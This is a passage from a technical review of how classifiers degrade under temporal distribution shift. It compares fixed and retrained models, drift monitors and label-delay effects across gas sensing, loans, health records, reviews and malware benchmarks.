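Many researchers compare a classifier's accuracy on new data with its accuracy on held-out data from its own period, without calculating A[t,t] for the later batches. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss*, prove when this comparison is enough to tell whether retraining would help. If the best achievable accuracy stays the same and the training samples are large, a classifier's accuracy falls if and only if a retrained one would do better. If the best achievable accuracy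 changes, the comparison can fail. Extra noise lowers accuracy even though retraining wouldn't help, and a fall in noise can hide a loss of accuracy that retraining would have repaired.

In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) measured how often this matters in practice. They predicted 242 medical outcomes, such as diagnoses and abnormal laboratory results, for a cohort of more than 1.6 million patients, and treated each outcome in each year as a separate task. They count a task as shifted if this year's model has a higher AUC than last year's on this year's patients, which is the first part of the decomposition with AUC in place of accuracy. By this definition, 98 of 1,010 tasks had shifted. The before-and-after comparison flagged 72 tasks, only 37 of which were among the 98.

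Two of their cases show how the lists differ. A model trained in 2017 to predict slow blood clotting did worse in 2018 than it had the year before, but a model trained in 2018 did no better, so retraining didn't help. For colonoscopies, the 2019 model had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019, so the before-and-after comparison found no problem, but a model trained on 2020 data did far better still. The share of patients having the examination fell from 1.2% to 0.8% that year.

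Agarwal and Nenkova also found, using Amazon reviews, that a classifier can score higher on later data without retraining and still do worse than one trained on recent data. The F1 score of a sentiment classifier trained on reviews from 2001 to 2003 rose from 69.9 in the first test period to 73.9 in the last. A classifier trained on the three years just before the last period scored 78.9 on it. The fixed-source curve alone would not have shown this five-point gap. They therefore treat the deterioration of an old model and the benefit of retraining as separate questions.

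A[t,t] requires enough labels from batch t to train a classifier, so a hospital can use it to help explain last year's scores but not to detect a problem with today's.

### Controls for size, class mix and starting batch

Luu et al. and Agarwal and Nenkova both kept training sets about the same size across periods and didn't pool past periods, because a growing training set would have raised scores by itself. A laboratory with batches as uneven as those in the gas data can sample training sets of equal size from them, but it should repeat the draw several times because one small sample may be unrepresentative. The result estimates staleness only at that sample size, so the laboratory still needs the scores from full batches, which show the performance a user would get.

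Class frequencies need similar treatment. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of ethanol samples and 75% of acetone samples, and these figures never change. Its accuracy is 85% when the gases are equally common, 91% when ethanol makes up four-fifths of the batch and 79% when it makes up one-fifth. A researcher can remove this effect by averaging the per-class accuracies with fixed weights, but this corrects only for class frequencies in the test data. A classifier trained mostly on ethanol will also tend to favour ethanol, so the training samples should have matching class proportions too.

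In the study of politicians' tweets, the class mix probably did affect the result. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Some of the 29.6 points may therefore reflect label shift rather than a change in how either party writes. Luu and colleagues did not match the classes for this task, so we can't tell from their scores how much each contributed.

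As another control, the laboratory can start from several batches, since batch 1 may be unusual. With the whole accuracy table, it can subtract each score from the same-period accuracy of the test batch and average the differences by lag. In the four-batch example, the average loss is 5 points at a lag of one, 13.5 at a lag of two and 29 at a lag of three, although the last figure comes from a single pair of batches.

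The order of averaging and subtracting affects the measured decay. Holzinger and Colletti average accuracy by the gap between training and test years, over many training years, which evens out the peculiarities of any one training year. They also calculate a "decay" score, the average of the diagonal minus the average of all tests on later periods. The diagonal counts each period once, but the second average counts late periods more often than early ones, because more models were trained before them. If later periods are harder, the score will show some decay even for a classifier whose accuracy does not fall with age. Subtracting within each test period before averaging avoids this.

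### Testing backwards in time

The entries below the diagonal of the accuracy table, which neither protocol uses, show how classifiers trained on later batches perform on earlier ones. They help to distinguish drift from later batches being harder to classify. If later batches are only noisier, a classifier trained on a late batch should still do well on an early one, provided the late batch is large enough to learn from. If the labeling rule has changed, classifiers trained on early batches should do badly on late ones, and vice versa.

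In the four-batch example, the classifier from batch 4 gets 66% of batch 1 right, 30 points below that batch's same-period accuracy. The loss in the forward direction is 29 points. Noise alone would not produce this pattern. The tweet results are similar. The model trained on 2020 tweets scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, compared with 91.4 for the model trained on 2015 tweets. The newer model was no better on old tweets than the older model was on new ones.

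These tests require classifiers trained on single periods. The models that Holzinger and Colletti tested on early years had also been trained on data from those years, so their high scores there show that they retained what they had learned from those years, not that the early data resembled the present data.

### Testing the inputs directly

A test on the inputs can detect the harmless movement in the last row of the first table, which accuracy cannot reveal. For example, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones would succeed easily if the room had become warmer. But such a test responds to any change, including many that don't affect accuracy.

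Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, show how common these false alarms are. They compared monitoring methods on 14 datasets, using models pretrained to classify tabular data. The change in accuracy from the original to the shifted data ranged from a gain of 9.4 points to a loss of 83.5. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which split the shifts into seven harmful and seven benign. MMD, a well-known test for a difference between two samples, caught most of the harmful shifts but also raised an alarm every time on five of the seven benign ones.

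Their method briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its earlier predictions on the new batch, while still classifying some labelled old examples correctly. This is easier when the new inputs lie far from the old ones. The method raised fewer false alarms than MMD overall, but on two benign datasets it still raised them more than 90% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues explain why no monitor of this kind can be perfect. If the labelling rule is unchanged, accuracy changes only when more or fewer inputs fall in the regions where the model makes mistakes. A monitor without labels for the new inputs can't locate those regions, so it also reacts to shifts elsewhere.

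Their definition of harm is again a before-and-after comparison, so it counts a noisier new batch as a harmful shift even if no model could do better on it. The same applies to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), which defines harm as excess loss relative to the original data and controls the rate of false alarms. This definition is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to trust today's predictions, but the comparison with A[t,t] is more relevant to deciding whether to retrain.

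A monitor with access to labels can check whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) trains two classifiers to guess whether an example is old or recent. One sees only the input, while the other also sees the label. If the label improves the guess, similar inputs now have different labels, which is concept drift. If only the inputs differ, it is covariate shift. When old and recent inputs hardly overlap, the method reports that they can't be compared, because there are too few similar inputs whose labels could be checked.

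Oda also tested whether the distinction is worth making. On simulated data in which the rule changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% in one case and from 86.7% to 91.7% in another. When only the inputs changed, retraining required 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. The method made no false alarms and missed no changes in 40 runs. But each simulated stream contained at most one change, halfway through, so it is unclear how well the method works when drift is slow.

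The method can also detect a return to old conditions. INSECTS is a benchmark in which the temperature changes at five known points. Oda compared the six resulting periods in pairs and found that the first, third and sixth had almost the same labelling rule, which a flat rolling curve would not have shown.

*WATCH* (2025) runs two monitors in parallel to diagnose the type of shift, one on the model's performance and one on the inputs. If both detect a change, the method attributes it to covariate shift. If only the performance monitor does, the method attributes it to concept drift. In Oda's reimplementation, the method detected strong changes within about 50 examples but missed three of five weaker ones. Oda's own method needed at least 500 examples to detect the strong changes.

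A change in the inputs alone can call for retraining, as a simple example from Hinder and colleagues shows. Each point has two coordinates, and its class depends on whether they have the same sign. If the first batch contains only points with a negative first coordinate, a straight line separates the classes perfectly. If the second batch contains only points with a positive first coordinate, the same line gets every example wrong, although the rule has not changed. A linear classifier needs retraining here because it can't represent the whole rule, but a sufficiently flexible method could keep both batches and learn both halves. Hinder and colleagues also tested eight learning methods on 11 datasets, and changes in the inputs alone lowered accuracy in almost every combination.

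### Changes that leave overall accuracy the same

Drift can also affect the labels or a model's confidence without changing the overall score. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 95% in one batch and 55% in the next is right both times, but much closer to being wrong the second time. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, therefore monitor one minus this probability. They prove that their index changes whenever the error rate does, and that it can also change when the error rate does not. The first result follows from how they group the values, which puts all the errors in a separate group. The second is the useful one for gradual drift, because it may give a laboratory some warning before the fixed-source curve starts to fall.

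An average can also hide losses in one group of examples. Cabrera Martin and colleagues therefore monitor errors separately in different regions of the input space, where they expect to find changes that the overall error rate dilutes. In the insurance data, 9.7% of tasks had shifted for patients as a whole, but 93.0% had shifted for at least some subgroup. The second figure needs careful interpretation because Ji and colleagues searched for the subgroup in which the old model did worst relative to the new one, and the search could use the outcome itself to define the group. A doctor who doesn't yet know the outcome could not always tell which patients belong to it.

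The usual benchmarks make it hard to estimate how often real drift is harmless. For *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets on which performance dropped substantially between the training and test periods, which excluded datasets whose inputs changed with little effect on accuracy.

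## Results for images, text, health records, loans and malware

Outside gas sensing, researchers seldom use the pure fixed-source and rolling protocols. They usually train the fixed model on several early periods together and include some or all of the older data when retraining. In most of these comparisons, retraining raised the score by about 1 to 25 points. But models trained mainly on recent data sometimes did worse than models trained on all past data.

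### Portraits, reviews and research papers

Holzinger and Colletti computed their temporal drift matrices for three datasets. The first contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which a model classifies as male or female. The second is a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, grouped by half-year, and the model predicts each review's star rating. The third contains titles and abstracts posted between 2000 and 2025 on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and the model assigns them to seven subject categories.

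Every model trains on all the data up to some cutoff. With the earliest cutoff, that means the first period alone, so the first row of the matrix is the fixed-source protocol. With the latest usable cutoff, only one later period is left to test on, and the result is the last score of the expanding-window protocol. For reviews, the two give these average squared errors, with each star rating weighted equally and lower numbers better:

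| Model family | Trained on early 2014, tested on all later half-years | Trained up to early 2023, tested on late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0.967 | 0.721 |
| Feed-forward networks | 0.993 | 0.789 |
| Convolutional networks | 1.002 | 0.818 |
| Recurrent networks | 1.101 | 0.710 |
| Frozen encoders | 1.351 | 0.921 |

Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, move from fourth place to first. Feed-forward networks, which average the words and ignore their order, drop from second to third. Holzinger and Colletti attribute such differences to what each design learns. A network that follows the exact wording fits the reviews of its own period closely, and its error grows faster as the language changes.

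More training data probably also helped the recurrent networks. They scored 0.108 below the feed-forward networks with the earliest cutoff and 0.079 above them with the latest, a change of 0.187. Their lead also grew, from 0.017 to 0.083, on held-out reviews from the last training period, for which the training data are not out of date. About a third of the change therefore occurs even without ageing, as we would expect if recurrent networks need more examples to learn well.

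The portraits show why someone who wants accurate predictions from an ageing model should compare models by their accuracy on later years rather than by how much accuracy they lose. The largest convolutional network lost 13.7 points between its own period and later years, while the smallest network of the simplest design lost only 7.1. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust once in use. Yet the convolutional network averaged 79.0% on later years, the highest of all 21 models, while the simple network averaged 62.3%. Guessing gets about 50%, so the simple network, which started at 69%, had little accuracy to lose.

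Those scores also depend heavily on the cutoff. Convolutional networks trained on portraits up to 1944 classified 97.0% of that year's portraits correctly and 80.3% of later ones. With a cutoff of 1978, they got 81.8% right for that year and 87.1% for later years, evidently because the 1978 portraits were harder to classify than most of those that followed. With a cutoff of 1905, every model family averaged between 45% and 50% on later years. All the same-year accuracies for 1905 are multiples of 10%, which suggests that the test set contained only a handful of portraits and the training set not many more, too few for a fixed-source score to reveal much about drift.

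On the research papers, the model families differed little. Those trained on 2000 alone had an average AUC between 0.88 and 0.94 on later years, and those trained up to 2024 had between 0.94 and 0.96 on 2025. But even the classifiers trained on 2000 relied on language models pretrained on later text. The frozen encoders are pretrained language models, and all the other text models use word representations from RoBERTa, which dates from 2019 and was trained on text from nearly two more decades. These classifiers could not have been built in 2000, and without the later text their performance would probably have declined faster.

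### Loans

Rahman and Tabassum (2026) made a cleaner comparison using consumer loans in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*. Their data covered 1.35 million loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, about a fifth of which defaulted. A model built from decision trees predicted default from ten facts about the borrower and the loan, such as income, credit score and purpose. They trained the static version once, on all loans issued before 2010, and trained the other version from scratch every year on loans from the previous three years. They tested both versions on the same loans, year by year, from 2010 to 2018.

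The static model had a mean AUC of 0.608 and the retrained model 0.661. The two share the same score for the 2010 test because the retrained model's three-year window, 2007 to 2009, covers all the data the static model trained on. Excluding 2010 raises the average gap from 0.053 over nine years to about 0.059 over eight.

A third version kept the old model but adjusted its probabilities every year to match the previous year's defaults. This reduced the average error in the probabilities from 0.035 to 0.026 but left the AUC at 0.608. We should expect the AUC to stay about the same, because recalibration moves the probabilities up or down but keeps the borrowers in practically the same order. Recalibration would have been enough if only the overall default rate had changed, but retraining also improved the order.

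We can't tell how much of that improvement came from newer data rather than more data. The static model was trained on only the first two and a half years of a dataset that eventually reached 1.35 million loans, and later three-year windows may have been far larger. Cutting every later window down to the size of the first would have separated the two effects.

Rahman and Tabassum also tested a policy that updates the model only when the data have shifted past set thresholds. Over nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice. It reached an AUC of 0.641, which is about 62% of the way from no updates to retraining every year. However, they chose the thresholds after looking at the drift and the scores over the whole test period. A lender in 2010 would have had to guess them, so the 62% is probably optimistic.

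They were mainly interested in how steady the scores are. They added up the absolute yearly changes in AUC and in calibration error, and found an average change of 0.0321 for the static model and 0.0309 for yearly retraining. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew the nine years at random, with repeats, and recalculated the changes. The static model's value fell just below its 95% interval of 0.033 to 0.078. Under gradual drift, neighbouring years resemble each other, but random draws put very different years side by side. The intervals therefore exaggerate the changes and cannot show which policy is steadier.

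The retrained scores also depend on treating every loan's outcome as known by the end of the year it was issued, although defaults often take longer to appear.

### Tables sorted into a stream

Cabrera Martin and colleagues created shift artificially in tables without dates, including census records and measurements of wines and breast tumours. They grouped the rows of each table into five clusters of similar rows, then released the clusters one after another in a repeating cycle. This is covariate shift, but it is sudden and recurring, so we can learn little about slow drift from the results.

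The train-once model learned from the first batch. The retrained model learned after every batch from a moving window of up to 1,500 rows. These are average accuracies over the three classification tables for five of the 11 methods:

| Method | Trained once | Moving window | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 75.4% | 80.5% | +5.1 |
| Logistic regression | 75.4% | 76.3% | +0.9 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 67.7% | 78.2% | +10.5 |
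| k-nearest neighbours | 61.8% | 75.4% | +13.6 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 46.8% | 71.6% | +24.8 |

Logistic regression ties for first among the 11 classifiers when trained once, but comes fifth when retrained on a moving window. XGBoost rises from fifth to second with retraining. A linear rule learned from one cluster may still work fairly well on the next, whereas decision trees and nearest neighbours gain most from fresh data because they have little basis for predictions where they have seen no examples.

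Retraining did worse than training once in a few cases. On the census records, logistic regression got 82.0% when trained once and 81.7% with the moving window. On the wines, a similar linear method fell from 48.6% to 46.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller loss could easily be chance. Another plausible reason for such losses is that the clusters return after a short window no longer contains their earlier examples. After one full cycle, a model that kept all earlier batches would have examples of every cluster, all still valid because the labels never change. None of the strategies in the study kept all earlier batches.

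Frequent retraining also wasn't always necessary. On the census records, a random forest that updated only when its errors rose in some region of the data got 84.4% with four updates. With the moving window, it made 14 updates and got 84.1%.

### Databases that keep growing

Peleška and Šír (2026), in *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning*, more directly compared training on recent data with training on all past data. They studied neural networks that make predictions from databases with many linked tables, using 12 tasks from four databases that cover online advertising, Formula 1 races, a question-and-answer site and clinical trials. They trained one network from scratch on all past data. They fine-tuned the others, continuing from the previous period's network, on all past data, only the newest portion, or an equal mix of new and old examples.

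To look for drift, Peleška and Šír first trained networks from scratch on data up to different cutoff dates and tested them all on the same final data. Networks with later cutoffs did clearly better on ten of the 12 tasks. This is like reading down one column of the accuracy table, so the difficulty of the test data cannot explain the trend. Peleška and Šír attribute it to concept drift. But the training sets grew with every cutoff, roughly exponentially for the question-and-answer site, and more data could produce the same trend without any drift. They also point to changes in the average label, which on their own could be label shift.

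Fine-tuning on the newest portion alone did better than fine-tuning on all past data on seven tasks, worse on three and the same on two. Many of the differences are tiny. Among the clearer ones, the AUC for predicting whether a racing driver fails to finish was 0.818 with the newest data alone and 0.763 with all data. For predicting a driver's finishing position, the newest data alone did worse, with an average error of 3.41 places against 3.26. The network fine-tuned on the newest portion alone had still been trained on older data in earlier rounds, so it retained more from that data than a classifier under the rolling protocol would.

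The newest-only network also beat the one trained from scratch on eight tasks, lost on three and tied on one. However, the comparison favours fine-tuning because each round of training was limited to 2,000 steps of 128 examples. A network trained from scratch could train on at most 256,000 examples, while the fine-tuned network could train for another 2,000 steps in every round. For predicting who would earn a badge on the question-and-answer site, 256,000 examples is less than 8% of the 3.39 million available. The fine-tuned network's higher AUC on that task, 0.890 against 0.882, may come only from its extra training.

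Peleška and Šír also propose a score that gives more weight to the near future. An example in the i-th period after training gets a weight proportional to

(1 − α)^(i−1)

The score weights every example equally when α = 0 and depends almost entirely on the next period when α is close to 1. In the four-batch laboratory, where the fixed-source accuracies were 90%, 74% and 65%, the score would be 76.3% for α = 0, 81.9% for α = 0.5 and 88.3% for α = 0.9 if the batches were equal in size. Because the score for the same classifier changes with α, anyone who reports the score has to report α too.

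The choice of α can change the ranking. For finishing positions, the network trained from scratch had the lowest error with α = 0, at 3.11 places against 3.41 for the newest-only network. With α = 0.9, the newest-only network had the lowest error, at 3.29 places against 3.36 for the network trained from scratch. This second result is weak because test periods for this task average only 28 examples and repeated runs differed by more than the gap between the two networks.

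### Eval-Fix and Eval-Stream

Yao and colleagues call the fixed split of their *Wild-Time* benchmark *Eval-Fix* and its stream evaluation *Eval-Stream*. Eval-Fix trains on all periods up to the split. If R(t) is the score in test period t, it reports

average = sum of R(t) over the test periods ÷ number of test periods

worst = lowest R(t) in any test period

Eval-Stream trains at every period t and tests on the next K periods. If R(t,j) is the score in period j of the model trained at t, and T is the number of training periods, it reports

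average = sum of R(t,j) over all t and over j = t+1 to t+K ÷ (T × K)

worst = sum over t of the lowest R(t,j) among the next K periods ÷ T

The second "worst" score averages each training batch's lowest score, so it is usually higher than the true minimum. In the four-batch laboratory with K = 2, only batches 1 and 2 have two later batches to test on. The scores are 90% and 74% for batch 1, and 81% and 78% for batch 2. The Eval-Stream average is therefore 80.8%, and the worst-case score is (74 + 78) ÷ 2 = 76%, while the lowest single score is 74%. With K = 1 and ordinary training on one period at a time, the Eval-Stream average is the same as the rolling average. Lin and colleagues also test one step ahead when they measure next-domain accuracy in their photograph benchmark, CLEAR.

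The next table gives the Eval-Fix results in per cent, first for ordinary training on all the training periods pooled. The last column is for a network trained on the same periods one after another, so the most recent ones influenced it most.

| Task | Training years | Test years | Pooled, held-out data from training years | Pooled, test years | One period after another, test years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
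| Sex, from school portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| Land use, from satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| Death in hospital (AUC × 100) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 |
| News category, from headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| Subject of research papers, from titles | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 |

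Yao and colleagues give different splits for the satellite images in different parts of their paper, and the years above are the ones that match their image counts. They also report an average drop of 20% across the benchmark, but the drops for pooled training in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the score on the training years.

More emphasis on recent data helped on three tasks and hurt on three. The clearest effects were on research papers, where it raised the score by 4.4 points, and on satellite images, where it lowered the score by 9.8. A subject's vocabulary changes, so old paper titles can mislead a classifier. Many buildings and fields look much the same from year to year, and there are 62 kinds of land use to learn, so old satellite images may still be useful. The results for portraits and hospital patients are less certain, because the pooled model's scores across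 repeated runs had standard deviations of 6 points on portraits and 9 points on patient deaths.

Results on the papers may also understate the effect of time, because Yao and colleagues sorted the papers by the date of their last update. A paper written in 2007 and revised in 2009 counts as a 2009 paper. This mixes older vocabulary into later years and makes the years look more alike than they were.

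The Eval-Stream horizon is ten years for portraits, six for satellite images and research papers, three for headlines, and one three-year block for hospital records. For headlines and papers, a model trained on the last period before the Eval-Fix split is tested on the same years as the Eval-Fix model, so only the training data differ. For papers, the Eval-Fix source has about 1,017,000 training examples, while 2016 alone has about 121,000. Training periods also differ in size, as the gas batches did. There are 1,338 satellite images from 2007 and 21,404 from 2012, so an average over training years mixes well-trained and poorly trained models.

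The two evaluations mostly give similar results for the methods, but Yao and colleagues report some differences. They compare incremental methods, which carry a model from one period to the next, with invariant methods, which look for patterns that hold in every time window. On satellite images under Eval-Fix, the four incremental methods score about 44%, while four of the five invariant ones score between 45% and 54%. Under Eval-Stream, the invariant methods generally lead, but the incremental ones do better on some tasks, including satellite images. The opposite seems to happen with hospital readmissions. All the incremental methods lead under Eval-Fix, scoring 62% to 66% against 56% to 59% for the invariant ones, but readmissions are not among the exceptions under Eval-Stream. The invariant methods could store unlimited past data, which may have helped them under Eval-Stream.

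Neither group consistently beat ordinary training on pooled data. Under Eval-Fix, ordinary training narrowly beat the other 12 methods on satellite images and was within a point of the best method on headlines.

### Health records

The hospital records in the benchmark come from one medical centre in Boston. To protect patients' privacy, the database gives each admission date only as a three-year range, so the 12 years of data are divided into four periods. Eval-Stream therefore has three one-step tests per task, too few to distinguish a trend from one unusual period. The ranges also hide any gradual change within them.

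In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the actual years for an earlier version of these records and traced the largest drop to 2008, when the hospital replaced its record-keeping system. The AUC of a random forest trained on older records to predict deaths fell by 0.29. It fell by only 0.06 when they first combined the raw entries into expert-defined medical concepts, so that two names for the same blood test became one input. Most of the loss therefore came from the change in how the hospital recorded its patients. Retraining on data from the new system would also have helped, but only once enough patients had passed through it.

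Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022), in *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, compared training on all past data with training on a recent window across five medical datasets. In an expanded version the following year, they reported that training on all past data worked best in many cases and training on a recent window in others. A sudden change such as a new record system favours a recent window, because it makes much of the old data unusable. When medical practice changes slowly and the outcome is rare, a hospital has more reason to train on all past data.

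### Malware

Tests of malware classifiers have a further complication, because researchers often collect malicious and harmless apps from different sources. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, propose three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same time. Otherwise a classifier can score well by recognising how old an app is.
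- The share of malware in the test data must match what users meet, which they estimate at about 10% for Android apps.

The malware study trained classifiers on one year of apps and tested them on each of the next 24 months, which is a fixed-source test with a large first batch. It favors the F1 score over accuracy because so few of the apps are malware that a program calling every app harmless would have high accuracy.

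They summarise the resulting curve by its *area under time*, or AUT. With scores f(1) to f(N) in N test periods,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × sum of [f(k) + f(k+1)] ÷ 2, for k = 1 to N − 1

The AUT is the average height of the straight lines joining neighbouring scores, so the first and last periods get half the weight of the others. For the fixed-source accuracies of 90%, 74% and 65%, the AUT is (82 + 69.5) ÷ 2 = 75.8%, close to the ordinary average of 76.3%. For the rolling accuracies of 90%, 81% and 88%, it is 85.0%. The same formula applies to both curves, so an AUT is meaningful only when reported with the protocol and the number of periods.

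*LAMDA* (2025), a newer benchmark, has more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, which allows tests at much longer lags. About 37% of the apps are malware. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, rises with the share of malware, so F1 scores on the full collection will tend to be higher than on data with 10% malware. To compare the scores, researchers would have to resample the apps so that both datasets have the same share of malware.

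### Fixed and retrained scores side by side

Only the loan study and the sorted tables tested the fixed and retrained models on the same data. For portraits, reviews and papers, the fixed score is an average over all later periods and the retrained score comes from the final period alone, so the gap between the scores also depends on how difficult each period is. The leading method changed only for reviews, where recurrent networks overtook transformers. On the sorted tables, the random forest led or tied for the lead in both evaluations, and the changes in ranking were among lower-placed methods.

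| Field and method | Fixed score | Retrained score | Gap | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults, decision trees (AUC) | 0.608 | 0.661 | +0.053 | Probably the size of the training sets |
| Sorted tables, average of 11 methods (accuracy) | 65.8% | 75.1% | +9.4 points | First batch against a window of up to 1,500 rows |
| Portraits, convolutional networks (accuracy) | 45.0% | 96.4% | +51.4 points | Very small first batch; retrained model kept all past data; test years |
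| Reviews, recurrent networks (squared error, lower is better) | 1.101 | 0.710 | −0.391 | Retrained model kept all past data; test periods |
| Research papers, transformers (AUC) | 0.935 | 0.963 | +0.028 | Retrained model kept all past data; test years; word representations from 2019 in both |

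## When the labels of the previous batch arrive late or not at all

Retraining a classifier on the previous batch requires that batch's labels, which in many tasks don't exist yet. An online advertiser, by contrast, learns of a click within seconds, and after a short wait it can count everyone else as not having clicked. With daily batches, practically all of yesterday's labels are ready this morning.

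A hospital that predicts whether patients will return within 15 days has to wait up to 15 days for each label. On 1 April, it has complete labels only for patients who left by the middle of March. Some who left later have already returned, but the outcomes of the others are still unknown. If the hospital trains on every label it has, its late-March examples will all be readmissions. Prati and de Faria (2026) describe the general form of this bias in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. If the delay depends on the label, the class that is confirmed first is over-represented among the available labels.

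Loans are the extreme case of late labels. Rahman and Tabassum retrained their loan-default model every year on loans from the previous three years. If every loan took three years to settle, the newest loans with complete outcomes at the start of 2013 would be those from 2009, so the three-year window would cover 2007 to 2009. The static model was trained on exactly those loans, so the two models would be identical in 2013, and neither could have been trained earlier.

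### A delay of m batches

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true label. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes immediate labels, delayed labels and infinitely delayed labels, which never arrive. The rolling protocol assumes that all the labels of batch t−1 arrive before batch t. If they take m batches longer, the newest batch available for training is t−1−m, which is m+1 batches before the test batch instead of one, and the classifier's score on batch t changes from A[t−1,t] to A[t−1−m,t].

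Early in the series, there may be no batch whose labels have arrived. We therefore assume that the laboratory labelled batch 1 in an initial calibration and uses the classifier trained on it until newer labels arrive. In the four-batch example, a delay of one batch gives the scores A[1,2], A[1,3] and A[2,4], which are 90%, 74% and 78%. Their average is 80.7%, compared with 86.3% for the rolling protocol and 76.3% for the fixed-source protocol. With a delay of two batches, the laboratory uses the batch 1 classifier on every later batch, so its scores are the fixed-source scores.

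The moving-threshold model shows the same thing over ten batches. With the threshold rising by 0.2 per batch, these are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Label delay in batches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 83.7 | 82.4 | 80.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 | 74.2 | 73.1 |

The first figure is the rolling score and the last is the fixed-source score. A competing method that ignores the drifting measurement and always scores 80% would lose to the threshold method at a delay of two batches and beat it at a delay of three. A researcher who ranks methods by their rolling scores should therefore check that the labels would have arrived in time.

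### Which prediction to score

Before an example's label arrives, the classifier may change as labels for older examples come in. Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet (2020), in *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, therefore let later predictions replace the first one. An airline could predict at departure whether a flight will be late and revise the prediction during the flight. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) reports that first predictions are typically less accurate than final ones, especially under drift.

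Revised predictions are useful only if someone can still act on them. A bank has to approve or block a card payment when it happens, so a better prediction a week later comes too late. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, concentrates on the first prediction, which is also the one that A[t−1−m,t] measures.

Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, scored the first and revised predictions of 15 classifiers. In half of their artificial streams, the labelling rule changed gradually over 10,000 examples, and the labels came 2,500, 10,000 or 20,000 examples late. First predictions got worse as the delay grew relative to the duration of the drift, but revising them reversed most of the decline.

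Some of that loss probably has nothing to do with drift. If labels arrive 20,000 examples late, a learner that starts without labels makes its first 20,000 predictions untrained, which is a fifth of each 100,000-example stream. The loss was also much the same when the rule changed abruptly. The six real datasets are better evidence because their delay was at most 1% of the stream. On these, revision helped where the data were drifting and made no difference where they were stable.

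*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much delay lowers accuracy on four image datasets. At each step, the network predicts labels for 64 or 128 images and trains on labels from d steps earlier. When the task was to identify where a photograph was taken, accuracy fell from 20.2% without delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. On school portraits, the same delay lowered accuracy by 34 points, but 100 steps was a third of the whole portrait series.

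About half of the loss on the photographs came from the first ten steps of delay. Steady drift in the moving-threshold model produces the opposite pattern, with little loss at first and more later. One possible reason for the early loss on the photographs, which Csaba and colleagues mention, is that images of the same category arrive in bursts, so very fresh labels are useful even if nothing drifts.

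### Labels for only some examples

Sometimes labels arrive for only part of a batch. If a laboratory checks a random tenth of its readings, the accuracy on that tenth is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the accuracy on the whole batch. A lender has a harder problem because it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and a classifier rejects 300, of whom 120 would have defaulted. Of the 700 it approves, 80 default. The lender sees 620 correct decisions out of 700, an accuracy of 88.6%. Across all 1,000 applicants, the classifier was right about 620 + 120 = 740, or 74%.

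The lender could find this out by giving loans to a random tenth of the people the classifier rejects. About 12 of those 30 would default, which suggests 120 defaults among all 300. With so few loans, the estimated overall accuracy would typically be off by nearly 3 points, and the lender would lose money on the defaults. Prati and de Faria propose filling in the missing labels with the classifier's own probabilities, after correcting these against the labels that have arrived. In some of their tests on real data, this recovered the true recall, the share of a class that the classifier finds, but it only partly corrected other measures. Without any random loans, the lender could not check the probabilities for rejected applicants.

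Missing labels of this kind may affect the rolling protocol more than the fixed-source one. The fixed-source classifier trains on batch 1, which may date from before the lender used a classifier. Every later batch has labels only for people whom the previous classifier approved, so a classifier retrained on one would learn only from those people.

A laboratory can also pay an expert to label chosen examples. The 2021 survey recommends that such evaluations report the cost of the labels and how long they take to arrive. An evaluation that ignores the wait will show the classifier improving faster than it could in practice. This applies to the methods in the gas studies that use 50 labels from the target batch, since someone would have to supply these labels before the method could classify the rest of the batch.

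### A classifier that labels its own training data

Between the two protocols lies a method for laboratories that have labels for batch 1 and only inputs after that. In gradual self-training, which Kumar and colleagues analysed, the laboratory proceeds as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples of batch 1.
2. Use it to predict a label for every example in batch 2.
3. Train a new classifier on batch 2 as if those predictions were the true labels.
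4. Repeat with batch 3, using the classifier from batch 2, and so on.

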